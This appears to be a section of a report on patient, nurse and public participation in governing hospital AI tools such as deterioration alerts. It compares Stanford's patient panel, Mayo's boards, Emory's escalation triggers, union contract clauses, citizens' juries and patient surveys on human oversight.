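Unions can give staff power outside the hospital's committees. The California Nurses Association represents about 25,000 University of California nurses, who ratified a contract that runs from 22 November 2025 to 2 January 2030. The university lists the new contract's Article 42 as "New Technology". The earlier contract already had a section on nurses' input, which the university proposed to "amend and clarify" in *UC to CNA Sunshine Notice 6.30.25* (Guzman, 2025).

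According to the student newspaper Daily Bruin (2025), the new contract gives nurses a central role in "selecting, designing, and validating new technology", such as AI tools. Nurses are involved earlier than in most consultation, so they can object before the university has paid for a tool. But this role is weaker than a veto, and it does not cover staffing the response to an alert, changing its threshold a year later or suspending it when it performs badly. The union negotiates for registered nurses, so patients and carers would need a separate way to take part in the decision.

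After a strike, more than 20,000 nurses at 12 private hospitals in New York City secured contracts that included AI safeguards for the first time, according to their union, the New York State Nurses Association. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), which is hostile to the union's leaders, reports that under one agreement, nurses who disagree with an AI recommendation may use their own clinical judgment. It adds that the clause does not stop hospitals from using AI to cut nurses' jobs.

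This limit soon mattered in a dispute at Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx. In *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), the union NYSNA says that Montefiore planned to replace 12 nurses with AI-powered software only months after the new contracts. These nurses read patients' charts and argue for insurers to cover their care. A union official said the plan violated the contract. Permission to disagree with software is of little use to nurses if the software replaces them. However, this is the union's account, and the dispute concerns insurance reviews rather than bedside alerts.

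The right to disagree addresses a complaint nurses have made. In a 2024 survey of 2,300 members of National Nurses United, 29% said they could not override AI with their own judgment, according to Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts*. The union surveyed its own members, who may be more critical of AI than other nurses.

Mission Hospital in North Carolina appears to have granted more power. Its 2024 contract bars the use of AI without union approval, according to the union's account in Healthcare Brew. The hospital did not respond to the outlet's request for comment. If the clause works as the union describes, it creates shared decision-making, because management cannot introduce a tool alone. But the union, like a German works council, represents staff, and it might accept a poor clinical tool in return for better pay.

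### Objections to wider participation

Critics have good reason to doubt that lay members can judge a validation study. A patient with no training in statistics will probably not notice that a vendor counted errors in a misleading way, so the committee should ask an independent data scientist to review the study. But statistical training is not enough to decide how many needless checks on patients are worth one earlier rescue. Nurses can describe what work those checks would displace, and patients can say which risks they would accept.

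The experts who prepare the options can influence the panel's choice. If they present only thresholds of 60, 65 and 70, the panel may never learn that 50 was possible. Lay members therefore need the right to ask for other options, and they need a source of advice outside the team that introduces and runs the tool.

Volunteers are unlikely to represent everyone on a ward, because they may have more free time, better health and more confidence with officials than the average patient. The professionals who design participation sometimes make this worse by speaking for patients. Schönfelder and colleagues treated the experts at their workshops as potential patients too, though they also got feedback from two patient organisations.

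Whether volunteers are typical of patients matters more for some tasks than others. A former patient can report that an alert woke her six times in a night, which is useful even if she is unlike most patients. A vote among ten volunteers is much weaker evidence of what patients in general would prefer. To find that out, a hospital could interview a sample of patients, with extra effort to reach neglected groups, or use a citizens' jury, in which recruited members of the public hear evidence and deliberate. Neither method would represent patients perfectly, but the useful comparison is with the people who would otherwise decide, and a committee of senior leaders does not represent patients either.

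Delay could be the most serious objection when a tool works. If a hospital with 2,000 admissions a month could cut mortality by 0.4 percentage points, the difference found in the CONCERN trial, each month of delay would mean about eight more deaths. The harm from waiting would be much less certain for Stanford's alert, whose estimated effect on deaths was close to zero.

A hospital can shorten the delay by consulting people while it tests the software silently, running it on current patients without showing staff the results. Liu and Liu suggest combining related reviews, reusing earlier consultations where the circumstances are similar, and giving optional tools with little impact a shorter review. A small clinic could use its existing patient advisory group and a few interviews instead of creating a new panel. Liu and Liu acknowledge that their proposals could still delay useful tools,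 tire participants and favour large hospitals, and that nobody yet knows the costs. Schönfelder and colleagues warn that leaving people out can also cause delay if staff reject the finished tool or invent workarounds.

Consultation may also be token, as when a hospital signs a contract and chooses a threshold before inviting patients to comment on the leaflet. Adding more patients to such a meeting would not help, because the hospital has already made the decisions. Liu and Liu argue that affected parties must contribute before the hospital fixes a tool's purpose and conditions, and that their input needs an accountable route to a decision.

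Suppose night nurses and bereaved relatives ask for a lower alert threshold at night, when fewer doctors are on the ward. Under this proposal, a named body would have to consider the request, disclose its members' conflicts of interest and publish its decision with reasons and any dissent. The body could still refuse, perhaps because the hospital has too few staff to answer more alerts. The nurses and relatives could then take any unresolved concern to someone outside the deploying team.

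A hospital could follow all these steps and still answer every request with the same polite refusal. Liu and Liu therefore want researchers to study whether participation changes a tool's purpose, conditions or safeguards. A hospital can start checking this by recording each request and its outcome. If the leaflet has changed several times over two years of meetings but the threshold, staffing and monitoring never have, participants have good reason to ask what power they have.

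## How hospitals have organised participation

Stanford Health Care, Mayo Clinic and Emory Healthcare in the United States and a large hospital system in Canada have each described how they govern AI tools. Their arrangements differ in who takes part, what those people see and when, and who makes the final decision. Stanford and Mayo each have a standing group of patients that only gives advice, which is consultation in the sense used earlier.

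### Stanford's Patient Partner Panel

Stanford Health Care requires a formal review of proposed AI uses, called a FURM ("fair, useful and reliable model") assessment. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Stanford wields a 'FURM' test on AI*, the three stages cover the tool's purpose, the feasibility of using it and its effects. HEAL-AI, a partnership between Stanford University researchers and the hospital system, carries out the ethical part of the review. Patients take part through its Patient Partner Panel.

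HEAL-AI's *Patient Partner Panel* reports that the volunteers joined in autumn 2024 from the hospital's existing programme for patient and family partners. They differ in health, disability, race, age and profession, and in whether they have been patients or carers. Some had long careers in computer science, while others were new to AI. Stanford taught them the basics of AI in person, offers them further events on AI and pays them for their time.

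Recruiting from an existing programme is quick and brings in people who know the hospital well. It also means Stanford chose from people who had already volunteered to help it. STAT's *How Stanford patients help expose ‘fault lines’ in health AI adoption* describes one member, who cared for his wife before and after a heart transplant, as "handpicked by Stanford". Patients who left the hospital angry about a missed diagnosis may be less likely to join such a programme, though they might have more to say about missed cases.

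HEAL-AI's *Our Process* describes what happens when a team proposes a tool:

1. HEAL-AI interviews the team about how the tool works and where it will fit into care.
2. It interviews eight to ten people from among the tool's proposers, the clinicians who will use it, and patients.
3. Panel members discuss the tool in a focus group.
4. HEAL-AI sorts the transcripts by theme and drafts a report with recommendations.
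5. The panel and a separate group of AI ethics experts review the draft.
6. The final report goes to the proposing team and to the hospital's Data Science Executive Committee, which decides whether the project goes ahead.

The HEAL-AI process is designed to take no more than 30 days and to be run by a small team that needs little technical knowledge of machine learning. It is meant especially to identify where developers, clinicians and patients want different things from a tool.

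Each focus group has four members, who meet by video call with a moderator from HEAL-AI. Before the meeting, they receive a plain-English explanation of what the tool does, why its proposers think it is valuable, what evidence exists on its performance, and how it might affect patients and staff. The way HEAL-AI writes this explanation matters a great deal, because a patient told only that a tool has 90% specificity might not realise that most of its alerts could be false.

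HEAL-AI also asks patients how a predictive tool should balance false alarms against missed cases. Every alert threshold depends on this value judgment, so asking about it brings patients closer to writing an intervention rule than a general discussion of trust or privacy would. But Stanford's deterioration alert was in use before the panel existed, so the panel had no part in choosing the original threshold of 65.

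### Ten members or fourteen

The panel's web page describes a group of 10 volunteers. *Engaging Patients in AI Governance*, an editorial about the programme by Mello, Nag and colleagues (2026), gives the number of recruits as 14. Most likely, the panel grew between autumn 2024, when the volunteers described on the page joined, and April 2026, when the editorial appeared. Alternatively, Stanford may have recruited 14 people and some of them left, so the number serving at any one time may differ from 14.

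The editorial describes monthly focus groups, while according to the web page, members take part "every couple of months". Both can be true if the web page refers to how often each member attends. With 10 members and four places in each monthly group, each member would attend once every two and a half months on average.

The number of people in each discussion matters more than the size of the panel. Suppose one patient in five would object to some feature of a tool. If the members were a random sample of patients, a focus group of four would have about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of including nobody who objects. The chance falls to about 11% with 10 people reviewing the draft report and about 4% with 14, which is a good reason to send the draft to everyone, as HEAL-AI does. The real chances of missing an objection could be higher, because volunteers from one programme are likely to resemble one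 another. The other members may also not think of anything new when they review a draft shaped by four people.

### What Stanford's patients can change

Stanford Health Care tells the public that patients and families help guide how it selects, introduces and uses AI tools. Their influence is indirect, because ethicists decide which themes in the transcripts belong in the report and combine them with what clinicians and developers said. Panel members can suggest revisions, but the executive committee can approve a tool even if every panel member opposes it. HEAL-AI's account of the process does not include a separate statement from patients to the committee or a right of appeal.

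According to HEAL-AI, its assessments sometimes help the hospital reject a tool because the risks seem to outweigh the benefits, or because the benefits are too small to justify the cost. The panel may contribute to such a rejection but has no power to order one.

Timing also limits patients' influence. A team has already chosen a tool and its purpose when the assessment begins, and clinicians are sometimes already piloting it. Patients can still affect the conditions of use, such as what the hospital tells people or how it monitors errors. The process HEAL-AI describes ends with the final report, so it is unclear whether the panel would have a say if the hospital later changed an alert threshold.

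Mello and colleagues write that people with long experience of care at Stanford can identify problems in the workflows where the hospital is introducing AI. For example, a patient who has spent weeks on a ward may know that the night staff wake her at four for one check and at five for another. A developer who sees two routine measurements in the medical record might not notice the problem.

It is harder to establish whether such comments have changed a particular alert, review or workflow. Stanford quotes STAT's report that patients are reshaping decisions on matters including alert fatigue, missed diagnoses and overnight blood draws, but does not name the tools or describe the decisions before and after patients commented. Its summary is evidence that the panel discusses practical features of care and that a journalist thought the discussions had influence, but it does not show that a rule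 changed.

HEAL-AI's *Resources* offers three complete ethics reports as examples. They cover software that helps radiologists write reports, software that summarises clinic visits, and software that estimates whether an appeal against an insurance denial will succeed and drafts the letter. None of these tools alerts staff when a patient is getting worse, so the reports are unlikely to describe a changed alert threshold.

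A record of one rule that patients changed would be more useful than a general statement that they had influence. For example, a hospital might plan to use AI to identify patients who can safely skip a routine blood test. The team proposing this might want to start with the most expensive tests. Patients on the panel might ask it to start with the tests that wake people at night, and to let nurses reinstate any test they think a patient needs. If the hospital published the original plan, the request and the final rule, outsiders could see what the patients had changed.

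### Mayo Clinic's separate boards

Mayo Clinic divides the work among three groups. Stroud, Anzabi and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence*, describe them as follows:

- The Health Data and Technology Advisory Board consists of patients and community members. It advises Mayo's leaders on AI and other digital technology.
- The enterprise AI translation advisory board consists of experts in fields such as medicine, data science and ethics. It assesses whether a tool is suitable for clinical use, tests how well it performs and studies how it would fit into clinicians' work.
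- The Biomedical Ethics and AI Advisory Council advises leaders on wider risks and creates policies for the institution.

Researchers, clinicians and administrators can present a project to the patient and community board, whose members give their opinions and raise concerns. Stroud and colleagues do not say that teams must present every project. If presenting is voluntary, a team that expects objections can avoid the board, whereas Stanford's formal review is compulsory.

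Mayo's board developed a framework of the subjects it considers important when it assesses an AI project. This is an advantage because members can raise the same concern with every team that appears before them. They could, for instance, ask each team what happens to patients whom its software does not flag. A panel that only answers a moderator's questions may never discuss what worries its members most.

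Stroud and colleagues argue that communities whose views medicine has often ignored should help assess AI, and that their contributions should ideally be central to a tool's design. They give too little detail about the membership of Mayo's board to judge whether the board achieves this. They do not explain how Mayo recruits or trains members or what happens when leaders reject the members' advice, and they do not describe a case in which the board stopped a tool or changed an alert.

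Separating the boards may limit patients' influence over intervention rules. The expert board examines performance and workflow, so questions about thresholds and reviewers are likely to arise there. Stroud and colleagues do not list patients among its members. A team could therefore discuss privacy and trust with patients, then decide with experts alone how many false alarms are acceptable. Joint meetings on the most consequential tools would reduce this risk.

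Diaz (2026) reports in *The new voice in health system AI decisions* that workers at Mayo, Kaiser and HCA, three large American health systems, also shape AI investments and the design of tools. Their involvement may help hospitals avoid alerts that nurses cannot respond to, but it gives patients no role.

### Emory's escalation triggers

Emory Healthcare in Atlanta leaves much of the decision-making about AI to its departments. Nabile Safdar, its chief AI officer, told Becker's Hospital Review that a single committee can become a "choke point" for new tools. Emory therefore encourages clinical specialties and other functional areas to develop their own AI governance, because they know what they need. Proposed uses with certain features go to a higher level for more scrutiny.

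These escalation triggers determine which level of the organisation reviews the use of a tool, unlike the review triggers discussed earlier. They include software that deals with patients autonomously, "agentic" software that carries out tasks by itself, conflicts of interest, and AI that staff use without authorisation.

Emory has a programme in which at-risk patients take their own blood pressure at home. As part of its intervention rule, the software quickly alerts a person if a reading is outside the safe range. Because the software also deals directly with patients, its use would probably need approval from above the department.

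A hospital alert like Stanford's might not meet any of the triggers that Safdar lists, because it goes to staff rather than patients. If the hospital had authorised it and nobody had a conflict of interest, one specialty could perhaps approve it alone, even though it affects other wards. Emory may have further triggers that would cover such a case. A hospital that copied this model could add two triggers, one for tools that affect who receives urgent care and one for tools that create work for staff outside the department that chose them.

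The approach also relies on departments to recognise their own higher-risk projects. A physician with a financial interest in a vendor may not think her interest affects her judgment. Someone outside the department would need to check a sample of the projects it did not escalate.

Patients receive the chatbot's reminders and the blood-pressure monitoring, but Safdar does not mention them among the people who govern either tool. The specialists he trusts to make decisions know a great deal about treatment, but they are less likely to know how patients feel about a machine that contacts them at home every day.

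### A Canadian system at the planning stage

*Establishing organizational AI governance in healthcare* (Kim, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) describes work with a large Canadian hospital system in the early stages of adopting AI. The researchers interviewed stakeholders to identify the organisation's strengths, gaps and priorities, and used a framework covering people, process, technology and operations.

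Interviews held before a hospital sets up a committee can influence the design of the governance system. A patient who joins an existing committee usually inherits its membership, agenda and voting rules. If she is interviewed earlier, she could argue that patients should have two seats, or that the committee should meet in the evening so that people with jobs can attend. A night nurse could point out that nobody is responsible for faulty alerts at weekends.

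"Stakeholders" can include patients or mean only managers and clinicians, so an interview study with stakeholders does not by itself show that patients took part, or that anyone outside management gained the power to stop a tool. People who helped plan a committee through interviews may also have no further influence once it starts work, unless the plan gives them or their successors a place on it.

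### The four arrangements compared

Of the four, only Stanford's has clear details of how the hospital chose and trained its patients.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they consider | When | Who decides | Patients' power to stop a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Patients and carers on the panel; proposers and users in interviews | An explanation in plain English, then a draft report | Before rollout, sometimes during a pilot | Data Science Executive Committee | None; they can advise against it |
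| Mayo | Patients and community members on one board, experts on another | Projects that staff present | When staff bring a project | Mayo's leaders, with advice from the boards | None described |
| Emory | Clinical specialties and functional areas | AI uses in their own field | During local review, with escalation for higher-risk uses | The specialty or a higher level | No patient role described |
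| Canadian system | Stakeholders, in interviews | The organisation's strengths, gaps and priorities | While it develops its governance | Not established | Not established |

Patients can also belong to the committee that reviews proposals. In Britain, the AI Centre for Value Based Healthcare, a consortium that develops and deploys medical AI, has a Data Allocation Committee made up of patients, clinicians, scientists and data protection experts. According to a guest article published by Understanding Patient Data, a British programme on the use of health data, the committee had by then been reviewing the consortium's proposals for four years. Two patients on the committee helped write the article.

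Patients who are committee members can respond during its discussions, which patients on Stanford's panel cannot do. If a data scientist tells the committee that a lower threshold is impractical, a patient member can ask why before the discussion moves on. At Stanford, the committee receives patients' earlier comments in a report, and someone else has to answer the data scientist. Membership does not give patients a veto, since two patients on a large committee can easily be outvoted.

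A hospital could also combine these arrangements. It could let departments handle minor tools, as Emory does, and send consequential ones to a trained patient panel like Stanford's. The panel could use a framework its members wrote, as at Mayo, and two members could sit on the committee that decides. This would still be consultation unless the hospital gave the patients a binding say.

### Evidence that participation changes decisions

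After a year, Michelle Mello and colleagues concluded in an editorial that patients at Stanford had provided "valuable, actionable insights" without delaying assessments. Mello and Danton Char run HEAL-AI, and the editorial's other two authors are patients on the panel. According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Healthcare AI*, the project's team also includes the hospital system's chief data scientist, and its funding comes from Stanford Impact Labs and the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute. These people know the programme better than outsiders do, but they also have an interest in its success.

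The claim about speed would be fairly easy to check. HEAL-AI could publish the start and finish dates of each assessment, with the number that took longer than 30 days. It could also compare how long these took with any similar assessments it completed before the panel began. The value of patients' advice is harder to measure, because an "actionable" insight is one the hospital could act on, whether or not it did.

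The accounts from the other hospitals also come from insiders. Stroud and colleagues acknowledge a professional stake in the ethical use of AI and do not present Mayo's approach as best practice. Safdar runs the programme he describes. Neither account compares decisions made with patients' advice to those made without it.

Most of the wider research on governance has not focused on participation. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a systematic review, identifies six processes that existing frameworks treat as critical, including risk assessment, validation and monitoring. Consulting patients is not one of them, though a hospital could do so during any of the six. The review compares what the frameworks recommend and does not test whether hospitals that follow them make better decisions.

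*Developing an AI Governance Framework for Safe and Responsible AI*, the protocol for another study, comes closer to a test. The researchers plan to refine a framework in workshops with clinical, operational and governance stakeholders, then apply it to three to five AI tools at a health care organisation to see whether it provides adequate oversight. This could reveal gaps in the framework but not what difference patients made, which would require a comparison with and without their advice.

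A hospital could make such a comparison with little extra work. Its committee would read the technical and clinical reports on a tool and write down a provisional decision, including the alert threshold, the reviewer and the monitoring plan. It would then read the patients' comments and record its final decision. With one assessment a month, the hospital would have 12 pairs of decisions after a year. If patients' comments changed three of them, the estimated rate would be 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 57%. Several hospitals would need to pool their results to get a precise estimate.

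Committee members who know that patients' comments are coming may anticipate them in the provisional decision, and the comparison would then understate patients' influence. The comparison would also not distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones, so independent reviewers would need to judge the two versions without knowing which came first.

Even a well-documented change to a rule may not affect patients' health. If a panel persuaded a hospital to lower its deterioration threshold from 65 to 60 at night, nurses would have more alerts to answer, but they might not hold the extra huddles, or the huddles might find little that staff could treat. Repeating Gallo and colleagues' comparison at 60 would estimate the effect of an alert at the new threshold, but it would not show that hospitals with patient panels generally choose better thresholds than those without.

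That larger claim would need evidence from many hospitals and many decisions. The CONCERN trial was large, but it tested only one tool. A panel advises on many tools and may make only a small difference to each, so its effect on deaths would be even harder to detect. Effects on the things patients asked the hospital to change might be easier to detect. If they asked for fewer needless checks at night, the hospital could count how often staff woke patients before and after the change, and confirm that missed deteriorations had not risen.

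## How patients and the public have judged human oversight

If a patient panel asks for fewer checks at night, most of the hospital's patients may still disagree. Researchers have asked larger or more varied groups about human oversight in surveys, interviews, citizens' juries and discrete-choice experiments. The answers differ, partly because the methods measure different things.

### What each method can establish

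A survey can estimate how common an opinion is if the people who answer resemble those who don't, but small changes in the question can change the result. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* covered 13,806 patients in 43 countries. Of these, 57.6% had a generally positive view of AI in health care, yet 71.4% preferred facilities that use it. In the United States, 65.8% of adults surveyed had low trust in their health care system to use AI responsibly, according to the University of Michigan's *Adults don’t trust health care to use AI responsibly and without harm*. A person could hold all of these views if she wants the software's help but doubts the organisation that runs it.

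Interviews and workshops are better for learning people's reasons and finding concerns that a questionnaire would miss. Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious optimism*, chose 20 people in the UK to get the widest possible range of views, and 17 of them identified with at least one minority or marginalised group. A sample chosen this way cannot show how common a view is. Alves, Alhussein and colleagues (2025), in *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management*, identified human oversight as one of five main themes in workshops that included 11 people with Parkinson's disease and six clinicians. This means that participants discussed oversight, but they may not have agreed about it.

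*Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* reports a discrete-choice experiment in which 596 people in Singapore chose repeatedly between hypothetical AI tools that differed in several features at once. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each feature mattered. Responsibility for decisions had a relative importance of 31.5%, explainability 27.7% and discrimination 15.9%. Three other features, including the quality of the AI's suggestions, made up the remaining quarter. Respondents particularly valued tools that left doctors responsible for treatment decisions.

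If switching from the least to the most popular arrangement for responsibility raises a tool's estimated appeal by 3 points, and the corresponding changes for all features, including responsibility, total 10 points, then responsibility has a relative importance of 30%. This percentage depends on the options in the experiment. If the best tool on offer is only slightly more accurate than a doctor, accuracy will look unimportant in the results, even if participants would care a great deal about a large difference.

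A citizens' jury gives a small, varied group of people time to hear evidence and arguments about a subject before they judge it. Their views may differ from those of most people, who have not heard the same evidence and arguments.

### How a citizens' jury works

Carter, Aquino and colleagues (2024), in *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?*, describe a jury of 30 people that met over 18 days in 2023. Its question was under which circumstances, if any, Australian health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. It had five main stages:

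1. Recruitment. A non-profit agency, the Sortition Foundation, posted invitations to 6,000 randomly chosen households. From the 109 eligible people who replied, it selected a group similar to the population in gender, age, ancestry, education and place of residence. It excluded clinicians and people who develop or introduce AI. Each juror received $1,015, and the researchers paid for travel and lent computers to those who needed them.
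2. Evidence. Over 15 days online, jurors read a handbook with four case studies and watched short talks by four experts, including one on the benefits of AI in health care and one on its risks.
3. Questioning. Jurors sent the experts questions and read their answers online. They then listed what they still didn't know, and the researchers looked for material to fill the gaps. Jurors also questioned the experts in person when they met in Sydney.
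4. Deliberation. Over a weekend, jurors discussed benefits, harms and bias in small groups whose membership often changed. They then drafted recommendations in their own words, heard comments from the full jury and redrafted them.
5. Report. A recommendation needed the support of at least 24 jurors. Some of the jurors presented the final list to the experts and to observers from interested organisations.

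Random invitations reduce self-selection but do not remove it. Fewer than 2% of households had an eligible volunteer, and those volunteers may have been more interested in AI or public affairs than their neighbours. The four experts and the lead facilitator belonged to the research team, which gave the team considerable influence over what jurors heard. The experts checked drafts of one another's talks to limit this influence.

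McKay, Williams and colleagues (2022) point out in *Public governance of medical artificial intelligence research in the UK* that researchers, not participants, usually set the terms of debate in forums such as citizens' juries. They also note that a jury disbands after reporting, so its members cannot learn from what happens next. A standing panel can follow a tool for years, though its members are less likely than jurors to represent the public.

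### What the Australian jury recommended

The jury made 15 recommendations, 13 of them unanimously. Jurors wanted a national charter for AI in health care and an independent body to manage it. The body would have members from all stakeholder groups and a chair independent of the health system and investors. This would give affected parties a role in national decisions, but not in ward-level ones such as choosing an alert threshold.

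None of the recommendations requires clinicians to check every output or specifies which outputs they should check. The closest would require training for health workers before they use an AI system, clear directions from professional bodies, and compulsory monitoring, auditing and reporting of misuse, poor outcomes and benefits. Jurors also wanted guidelines on patients' rights, partly because they thought patients should be able to accept or refuse AI and know the alternatives.

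Jurors may have thought human review of individual cases necessary even though they did not recommend a rule on it. During the discussions, they worried that clinicians would become complacent, rely too heavily on AI and lose skills. They had a weekend to agree on recommendations for a whole health system, so a rule about who checks a sepsis alert may have been too detailed.

They did want AI to perform at least as well as current practice before regulators approve it. An intervention rule needs a more precise standard, because a tool can miss fewer deteriorating patients than nurses do and still raise more false alarms.

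### Accuracy or an explanation

Two earlier juries in the UK considered a narrower question, whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes them less accurate. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) report in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* that 18 people met for five days in Manchester and another 18 in Coventry in February 2019. Most jurors were recruited through a job website, and each received £500 plus expenses. The organisers matched them to the population on several characteristics, including their comfort with automated decisions. An independent panel of three reviewed the materials for bias, and the people who ran the juries did not analyse the discussions.

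On the third and fourth days, jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donor kidneys to patients, screening job applicants and making decisions in criminal justice. For each, they chose between three systems.

| System | Stroke | Kidney transplant | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: less accurate than human experts, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
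| B: as accurate as human experts, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| C: more accurate than human experts, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In the two healthcare scenarios, 86% and 92% of jurors chose the most accurate system. They thought it would save lives, speed up treatment and waste fewer kidneys. Some compared a transplant match to a lottery win, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came out. They cared more about explanations for job applicants and offenders, who could use the reasons to improve their prospects.

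The jurors voted on explanations, not on whether a doctor should review a system's decisions. Before the juries began, 23 of the 36 jurors said they were not comfortable with systems making more decisions without human intervention as accuracy improved. In the transplant scenario, jurors still expected a doctor to deliver the decision and answer questions. They also asked who would be responsible for a wrong decision. Participants in the American discussions described in *Community perspectives on health AI* wanted explicit law on who would be responsible.

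One Coventry juror warned that doctors would sometimes wrongly follow a machine that was almost always right, especially if it gave no explanation. The juror was describing automation bias, which is the strongest reason to hesitate before applying the votes to an intervention rule. A patient may not need to know why the software matched her with a kidney, but without an explanation the doctor has less information for checking the match.

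The scenarios may also have favoured accuracy in other ways. The organisers chose accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, rather than taking them from real systems. Witnesses in the healthcare scenarios included a patient waiting for a kidney and a Stroke Association support worker. In the other two scenarios, the witnesses were recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the AI rather than be subject to its decisions. Jurors also had to assume that a more explainable AI would be less accurate, though van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that simpler models sometimes perform about as well as complex ones.

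In the Singapore study, explainability carried more weight than the quality of the AI's suggestions, which seems to contradict the juries. But its participants weighed six features instead of two, and they hadn't spent days hearing from witnesses. Having to choose between explainability and accuracy may matter more than the jury format. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, people used a slider to trade one for the other and also put accuracy first. In another survey, cited by van der Veer and colleagues, 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI when asked about it without any mention of lost accuracy.

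The UK juries had some influence. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces UK data protection law and helped fund the juries, used their findings in guidance on explaining AI decisions. Such influence is unusual, according to a review of health policy juries that McKay and colleagues cite, which found that decision-making bodies had considered few of those juries' rulings.

### Patient advisers and safety-net patients

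Most surveys of patients have asked about oversight more directly. Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, surveyed 21 members of patient and family advisory councils at nine sites of Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey hospital network, and interviewed 20 of them. Respondents opposed giving AI sole responsibility for treatment decisions, with an average rating of 1.38 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They agreed that all patients should know how AI is used in their care, with an average rating of 4.48.

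The average for a right to opt out was 3.33, which Stein and colleagues describe as neutral, but an average can hide disagreement. If 14 advisers had answered "agree" and seven "disagree", the average would be 3.33 and a hospital in that situation would have a dispute to resolve. The average would also be 3.33 if seven had agreed and 14 had chosen the midpoint, but then most of the hospital's patients would simply have no firm view.

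Of the 21 advisers, 95% were white and 81% had at least a bachelor's degree. Because they already advised the network, they may also have trusted it more than other patients did. In *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools*, Phelps, Vossler and colleagues (2026) surveyed a more varied group at a San Francisco safety-net health system, which serves many disadvantaged patients.

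| | New Jersey advisers | San Francisco patients |
|---|---|---|
| Number surveyed | 21 | 313 |
| How they joined | Volunteered after a presentation to their council | Answered an electronic survey (5% response rate) |
| White | 95% | 49% |
| Knowing about AI use | Average of 4.48 out of 5 for informing all patients | 92% wanted notice |
| Human oversight | Average of 1.38 out of 5 for AI deciding alone | 82% wanted clinician oversight |

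The two groups gave similar answers despite their differences, which makes it less likely that the desire for human oversight is limited to well-educated advisers. But the San Francisco respondents were also unrepresentative. Only 22% of the hospital's patients are white, less than half the share among respondents. Phelps and colleagues gave more weight to groups that responded less often, which reduced the white share to 40%. Weighting cannot correct for differences in opinion between respondents and non-respondents within the same group. If Hispanic patients who answer online surveys like AI more than those who don't, counting their answers more heavily will still overstate Hispanic patients' support for AI.

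Only 5% of the patients the researchers tried to reach responded, so the 82% of respondents who wanted clinician oversight make up about 4% of all those patients. Most of the patients who did not respond may well agree, but the survey cannot establish that.

About 64% of the San Francisco patients said they would trust AI recommendations given to their doctors for purposes such as detecting sepsis early or adjusting diabetes medicines. Patients who knew more about AI also saw more benefit in it. Phelps and colleagues see a role for patient education, but the survey cannot show whether learning about AI leads people to see more benefit in it or whether people who already like AI read more about it.

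### A wider survey of European patients

*What do patients think about AI in healthcare?* (2026) reports the results of a questionnaire by the European Patients' Forum, an umbrella body for 82 patient organisations. The forum sent it to its members and others in 2025 and received 874 responses. The main uncertainty is who chose to answer. People in patient organisations may be more ill, better informed or more willing to challenge doctors than other patients are, and a larger self-selected sample could have the same bias. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points for a result near 50%, but that margin does not measure bias from self-selection.

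If an AI and a doctor disagreed, 51% of respondents would seek a second opinion from another doctor, and 26% would ask for explanations from both the doctor and the AI before deciding. Only 3% would trust the AI because of its accuracy. This creates a practical problem for an intervention rule, because patients can ask for another doctor only if they know about the disagreement.

Stein and colleagues argue that clinicians need not tell patients when they override AI, since patients have already trusted them to weigh conflicting information. A Dutch survey summarised by the European Patients' Forum gives some reason for caution. Among patients who wanted information about AI, 76% were particularly interested in what happens if a doctor disagrees with the AI's diagnosis. A hospital could meet much of this interest by explaining in advance how it handles disagreements, without reporting every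 override. Patients who would want a second opinion would still need to hear about disagreements over important decisions.

European respondents also wanted more control than the New Jersey average suggests. About 38% would accept AI for background or administrative work but wanted a right to refuse its involvement in medical decisions. Another 30% wanted patients to have full control over any use, even scheduling. A further 29% would trust AI as long as health professionals oversaw the final decisions. On a hospital ward, a patient who refused AI involvement could lose an alert that other patients receive.

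### Blame after a missed diagnosis

Patients may judge oversight differently after something goes wrong. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (2026), by Jungmin Choi, Yeun Joon Kim and colleagues, reports two experiments, with 299 and 602 participants, on how people react to a hospital after a missed diagnosis. According to the University of Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science, where some of the researchers work, people were more likely to hold the hospital responsible, complain and consider legal action when the case involved AI than when it involved only a physician. They reacted less harshly when the physician had reviewed and interpreted the AI's recommendation instead of simply relying on it.

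The experiments measured how people respond to harm, because the diagnosis had already failed in the cases that participants judged. They don't show that the physician's assessment made care safer. A careful assessment can still end in the wrong answer, as it did for many of the physicians in Pakistan who received planted errors. To find out whether such assessments improve safety, a hospital would have to compare missed cases with and without them.

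A hospital could reduce blame without helping any patients by requiring doctors to add a paragraph of reasoning whenever they accept an AI recommendation. Its records would look better after a complaint, whether or not the doctors had reconsidered anything. But a hospital that expects more complaints about careless use of AI also has a good reason to give doctors time to review AI recommendations properly.

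### Where people accept less review

Few people seem to want the same level of review for every task. Among the European respondents, 72% were comfortable with AI analysing test results and images and 59% with it doing administrative work, but only 42% with it recommending medicines and 43% with it monitoring and predicting health conditions, the category that best fits a deterioration alert. Comfort with AI is weak evidence, though, that people would accept less review. A patient may be happy for software to read her X-ray because she assumes a radiologist will read it too.

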